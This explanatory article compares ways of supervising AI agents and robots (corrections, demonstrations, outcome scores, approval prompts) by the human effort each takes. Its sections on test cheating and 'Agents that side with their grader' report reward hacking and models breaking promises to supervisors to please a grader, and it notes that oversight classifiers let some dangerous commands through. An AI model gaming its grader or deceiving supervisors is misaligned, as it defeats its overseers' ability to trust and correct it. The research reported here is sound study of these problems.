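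Although disagreement predicts usefulness poorly, it was a better starting point for choosing which turn to test than a fixed rule. When the researchers always tested the last turn, success on one set of household tasks fell from 44.6 to 37.4 percent.

These runs were limited to 15 or 30 turns, which is shorter than many code repairs. The test of each hint relies on the teacher's assessment of the next three turns, so it can miss a benefit that appears later. It also requires extra computation and an environment that software can restore to an earlier state. If the result carries over to human overseers, a programmer could give one well-placed hint per run and skip most of the turns, which would matter far more for a person than for a model.

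### A hundred demonstrations or a hundred corrections

Human operators supplied most of the supervision in *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, October 2026), a study of eight robot tasks. The researchers trained a base policy for each task on 75 or 100 demonstrations, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections, in which an operator watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. They collected the runs with corrections in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. As in HG-DAgger, they used only the operator's actions from these runs.

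| Task | Base policy | With 100 demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Put books in a basket | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
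| Turn on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| **Average** | **25.6%** | **58.3%** | **93.9%** |

The success rate rose by an average of 32.7 percentage points with the demonstrations and 68.3 with the corrections. Each result on a real robot comes from only 25 test runs, so the numbers for single tasks are imprecise, but corrections did better than demonstrations on all eight tasks. In the two simulated tasks, a program carried out both the demonstrations and the corrections, and the person only decided when a correction should start and end.

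A developer who can bring in an operator only once would still get most of the improvement in these two tasks. When the operator corrected 100 runs of the unchanged base policy in a single batch, success reached 89.2 percent on the strawberry task and 80.0 percent on the fridge task. Four rounds added another 3.6 and 10.0 points.

As with the coding agents, training on the student's own behavior could hurt performance. On the strawberry task, success after four rounds was only 10.8 percent when the robot also learned from its own actions in the corrected runs. On the fridge task, including those actions made little difference (88.0 against 90.0 percent). Unlike Lauffer and colleagues' successful runs, the corrected runs included the robot's actions just before someone had to step in.

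### Equal numbers of runs and unequal effort

Someone demonstrating a task controls the robot from start to finish, while someone correcting a run may control it for only a few seconds. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different levels of experience correct the robot on the mug task over three rounds, and the operators were in control 12 to 20 percent of the time. 100 corrected runs therefore involve far fewer human actions than 100 demonstrations, which makes the result in the table more impressive.

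Demonstrating and supervising are closer in hours, because the operator has to watch the robot even when she isn't controlling it. A run of the four household tasks took about 83 seconds on average, so 100 runs take about 2.3 hours whether she demonstrates or supervises, not counting the time to reset the room. From the first round to the fourth, the time she spent in control per run fell by 72 percent, but Ai and colleagues didn't measure her total time. She also has to return for every round, and retraining the policy for a household task takes about seven hours on eight processors.

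*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods by how much data people recorded instead of by the number of runs. When the robot was about to fail, the operator had to move it back to a familiar position, complete the current step, and then end the run. On a task where two robot arms put a shirt on a hanger, this matched the performance of full demonstrations with at most half as much data. Ordinary HG-DAgger corrections also beat demonstrations, but by less.

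Moving back can undo progress, but there are many familiar positions to return to, and reaching one takes less precision than fixing the problem from an awkward position. Once the robot has learned to back up, it can try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, the robot will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. Demonstrations seldom teach robots to recover this way. Hu and colleagues examined a sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found that fewer than 4 percent of the recordings contained a recovery.

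After five hours of data, their robot hung up the shirt in 78.3 percent of attempts. An earlier project had reached 75 percent with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two projects used different robots and policies, so the factor of two measured within one laboratory is the safer estimate of what corrections save.

### Whether longer tasks benefit more

If compounding errors explain the advantage of corrections, that advantage should grow with the length of the task. None of these experiments tested this by varying only the length. The eight tasks in *I3L* differ in length, but the advantage doesn't grow with length.

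| Tasks | Average length | Advantage of corrections over demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Mug and peg | about 24 seconds | 34 points |
| Two simulated tasks | about 30 seconds | 48 points |
| Four household tasks | about 83 seconds | 30 points |

This is weak evidence against the theory, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The household robot used an extensively pretrained policy, and demonstrations alone brought it to 66 percent, which left less room for corrections to do better.

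The results are also consistent with Foster and colleagues' proof that interaction has no general advantage when oversight is counted in runs, because corrections can still help a student that can't represent its expert's behavior. This may be true of a robot with three cameras that learns from a person who sees and feels more than it does, or a model with 4 billion parameters that learns from one with 30 billion. But none of the teams measured how well their students could have copied the expert in principle, or how much a single mistake lowers performance, so the experiments can't show which of the theory's explanations is right.

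The gains were also much smaller for coding agents (around 4 points) than for robots in *I3L* (36 points). One reason may be that the coding agents rarely got completely lost after training. Before training, Li and colleagues' smaller student submitted a patch in only 52 percent of its runs. Demonstrations alone raised this to 98 percent, and mixed control left it there. Another language model classified 64 percent of the unsuccessful patches under mixed control as wrong solutions, rather than edits in the wrong file or code that didn't run. A correction can show the student how to get back to the right file, but a small model may still be unable to work out the fix.

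## Supervising tasks that last hours or days

At one minute per command, the programmer repairs the calendar library in under an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public AI models now succeed half the time on much longer tasks, ones that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This length doubles about every 3.6 months. After another year at that rate, it would be ten times as long, and a person would need almost seven working weeks to demonstrate a single task.

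### How researchers measure task length

The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The "50 percent time horizon" is the length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. It measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

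A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and failed about a third every time. A model trained with a method such as GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, would learn nothing from either group.

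The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks, because timing people on them takes so long. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation he tried.

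Everyday work is also messier than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI reported and 41 times the length Google reported. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers.

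### The cost of supervision at 30 minutes and 27 hours

The following table multiplies the number of labels by the time each one takes, using illustrative inputs. As before, each turn takes the programmer a minute to carry out and 20 seconds to read, so the two tasks have 30 and 1,620 turns. Checking a finished result takes her a tenth of the task's length, and writing automated tests takes a fifth of it. There are 100 different tasks, and an agent that learns from scores attempts each one 100 times.

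| Supervision | Labels | Time per label, 30-minute task | Total | Time per label, 27-hour task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 27 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Corrections, each from a different run | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 97 hours | 4.5 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Outcome scores from a person | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 500 hours | 2.7 hours | 27,000 hours |
| Outcome scores from tests | 100 sets of tests | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 5.4 hours | 540 hours |
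| Comparisons of two finished results | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 hours | 5.4 hours | 5,400 hours |
| Comparisons that require reading both logs | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 hours | 18 hours | 18,000 hours |

Nearly every total grows 54-fold because the task is 54 times as long, so length alone hardly changes the order of the rows. But it does affect which forms of oversight are practical for a developer. One person could provide most of them for the short task within a few weeks, while scoring 10,000 results of the long task by hand would take more than thirteen working years.

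Tests take the least human time because the programmer writes them once per task, however often the agent tries. Without tests, outcome scores take the most time of any form in the table. Scoring 10,000 results would take less time than giving 100 demonstrations only if checking a result took less than 1 percent of the time needed to produce it, or about 16 minutes for the long task. Some checks are that fast, such as when the task ends in a number that the developer already knows, which takes a few seconds to check however long the work took. But if the checker has to redo half of the long task each time, scoring 10,000 results would take 135,000 hours.

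Corrections take many hours here because the programmer has to read the log before giving each answer. If the programmer instead corrected 50 turns in each of 20 runs, at nine hours of reading per run, the total would fall from 4,500 hours to about 200. The corrections would cover fewer different situations, but the time saved is probably worth it for a 27-hour task. Agents also tend to take fewer actions than people, so the logs may be shorter than the length assumed in the table.

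The table assumes that the number of labels stays the same as tasks get longer, which is optimistic. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of that time beyond 30 minutes. Lengthening a task from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore adds much more difficulty than lengthening it from 3 to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases, and an agent that has more to learn will probably need more labels. In Ren and Xie's worst case for outcome rewards, the number of runs needed to keep the loss to a fixed share of the total grows with the square of the number of turns. Fifty-four times as many turns would then require about 2,900 times as many runs. People could not score that many, but automated tests could,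 using a large amount of computation.

### When software can check the result

Rebuilding an existing program is close to the ideal case for outcome rewards. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and automated tests check the copy. The original program can show the right behavior, so nobody has to work it out by hand.

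Progress has been fastest in fields where software can verify an answer, such as programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found that gains had accelerated on three measures weighted heavily towards these two fields. It cautions that other fields may not have sped up as much. This fits the claim that outcome rewards scale well when answers are easy to check, though AI companies have also deliberately focused on programming and mathematics.

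A check that is easy to run can still be inaccurate. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, software maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, objecting to the quality of the code and to violations of the project's conventions. If the same rate held for the calendar library, an agent that passed the tests in 80 percent of its repairs would produce acceptable patches in only 40 percent. More training on the same tests would not discourage the agent from writing the patches that maintainers reject, because those patches already pass.

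Agents can also pass a test by cheating. METR runs each model about 1,000 times, with six attempts per task. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several people then review the flagged runs. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Using AI to flag runs is a sensible way to help human evaluators, because people read only a fraction of the runs and still make the final decision. The process misses any cheating that neither the software nor the staff notice.

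### When only an expert can check it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a task that no test suite can score. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both without hesitation.

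Grading took days even though the authors had already spent months on these questions, so the study covers only two papers. Assuming two working days per paper, 10,000 such scores would take 80 working years.

Ordinary peer review is quicker but much less accurate. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice run an experiment in which two committees separately reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. If an agent were trained on such decisions, much of its reward would depend on luck, so it would need many more decisions to learn from.

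The final score also arrives long after the decisions that mattered. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, often after experiments too small to settle the question. A score of 1 or 2 on day six doesn't identify these early decisions. An expert who read an agent's notes on the first day could have told it to run a larger experiment, and that one correction might have helped more than several final scores.

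Kirgis and colleagues also tried AI reviewers. The agent could send drafts to a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

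The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. Both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same, so the study can't show whether the AI reviews recognize good research. Its side-by-side comparison of AI and expert reviews also doesn't show whether an expert would grade faster or better with the AI reviews.

### Agents that side with their grader

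Even an accurate check can stop being informative during training. An agent that pursues what its developer intends and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart, in which two copies of the same model are trained on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

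The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

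These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't carry over to released models. The documents may also have affected behavior by drawing attention to honesty, since both copies of the early model broke the promise far less often after reading them. The difference between early and late stages is better evidence than any single number. In a counterexample from Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents knew their grading criteria but dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments didn't support them.

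More scores from the same grader don't help the overseer, because an agent that wants only a high score also gets full marks. Her time is better spent finding flaws in the check. Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other developers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Tests that reward cheating may therefore do damage beyond the tasks they score. The risk is probably greater for long tasks, where any practical check covers a smaller share of the work.

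### Splitting a long task into parts

METR deliberately excludes tasks that divide easily, so an overseer can't easily save effort on a 27-hour task by splitting it into half-hour pieces and judging each one separately. For example, METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent already tried.

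Suppose we split the 1,620 turns of a long run among 54 reviewers, 30 turns each. If the pieces are independent, the reviewers can all work at once, and their reading takes nine hours in total. If each reviewer must first read everything that came before, the total rises to 44,550 turns, which takes 248 hours. A summary of the earlier work would save most of that time, but the reviewers would then depend on the summary, and probably on the agent to write it.

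The parts of a long task that are easiest to check may be the wrong ones to check. Kirgis and colleagues' agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. A reviewer who scored each piece of engineering would have given high marks to papers that the experts rejected. The agents were weak at deciding which question to pursue and when to start over. An overseer can review those decisions separately if the agent has to present its plan before acting on it.

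### How people supervise coding agents in practice

Anthropic has published data about Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, this share rises to more than 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions. Their interruption rate also rises, from 5 to about 9 percent. Both can rise together because someone who approves each action in advance has less reason to interrupt. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

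People were mostly supervising short stretches of work. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These numbers don't show whether staff still caught the mistakes that remained.

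More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for a single action, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. The earlier formula for yes/no answers gives at most 0.19 bits for a decision about an action and at most 0.96 bits for a decision about a plan. A plan takes longer to read, but people clearly give it more thought.

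Anthropic also had a research firm test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If an agent asked permission for one command in thirty, a 27-hour task would produce 54 requests.

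An automated check, which uses a separate classifier to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic sells the product, so the difference may be smaller in normal use. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

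The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still misses 11 percent of dangerous commands. That matters more as tasks get longer. If each run contained ten dangerous commands and the misses were independent, at least one would get through in 69 percent of runs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked commands in a row or twenty in one session. People may well review a few selected commands more carefully than they would hundreds, but the experiment didn't test that.

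These results come from judging single commands, which takes only a moment, so they don't show that software can judge 27 hours of work equally well. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study attempted something closer to that, but their accuracy is unknown.

### Overseers who are weaker than the agent

In tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks. Such models would learn little about these tasks from those people's demonstrations, since imitation trains a model only to reach the expert's level.

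Corrections can do harm. Suppose the agent and the programmer disagree about 100 commands, and she is right about 30 of them. Training on all her answers would improve 30 choices and worsen 70. If she corrects the agent only when she has a specific reason, she might give 30 answers and be right in 25, so training on them would improve 25 choices and worsen 5. Knowing when to step in can matter more than knowing what to do, as it did in the RLIF simulations.

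The supervisor may also know things that the agent doesn't. METR's test tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. A programmer who couldn't have carried out a 27-hour database migration may still know that one customer relies on the old date format. By correcting the agent, she gives it information about what the work is for, which stays useful however skilled the agent becomes. She can convey the same kind of information by comparing two results, if she notices the difference between them.

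People are also still better than models at some kinds of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human demonstrations and corrections should still be valuable for such work, but experts need a long time to produce and check a good answer.
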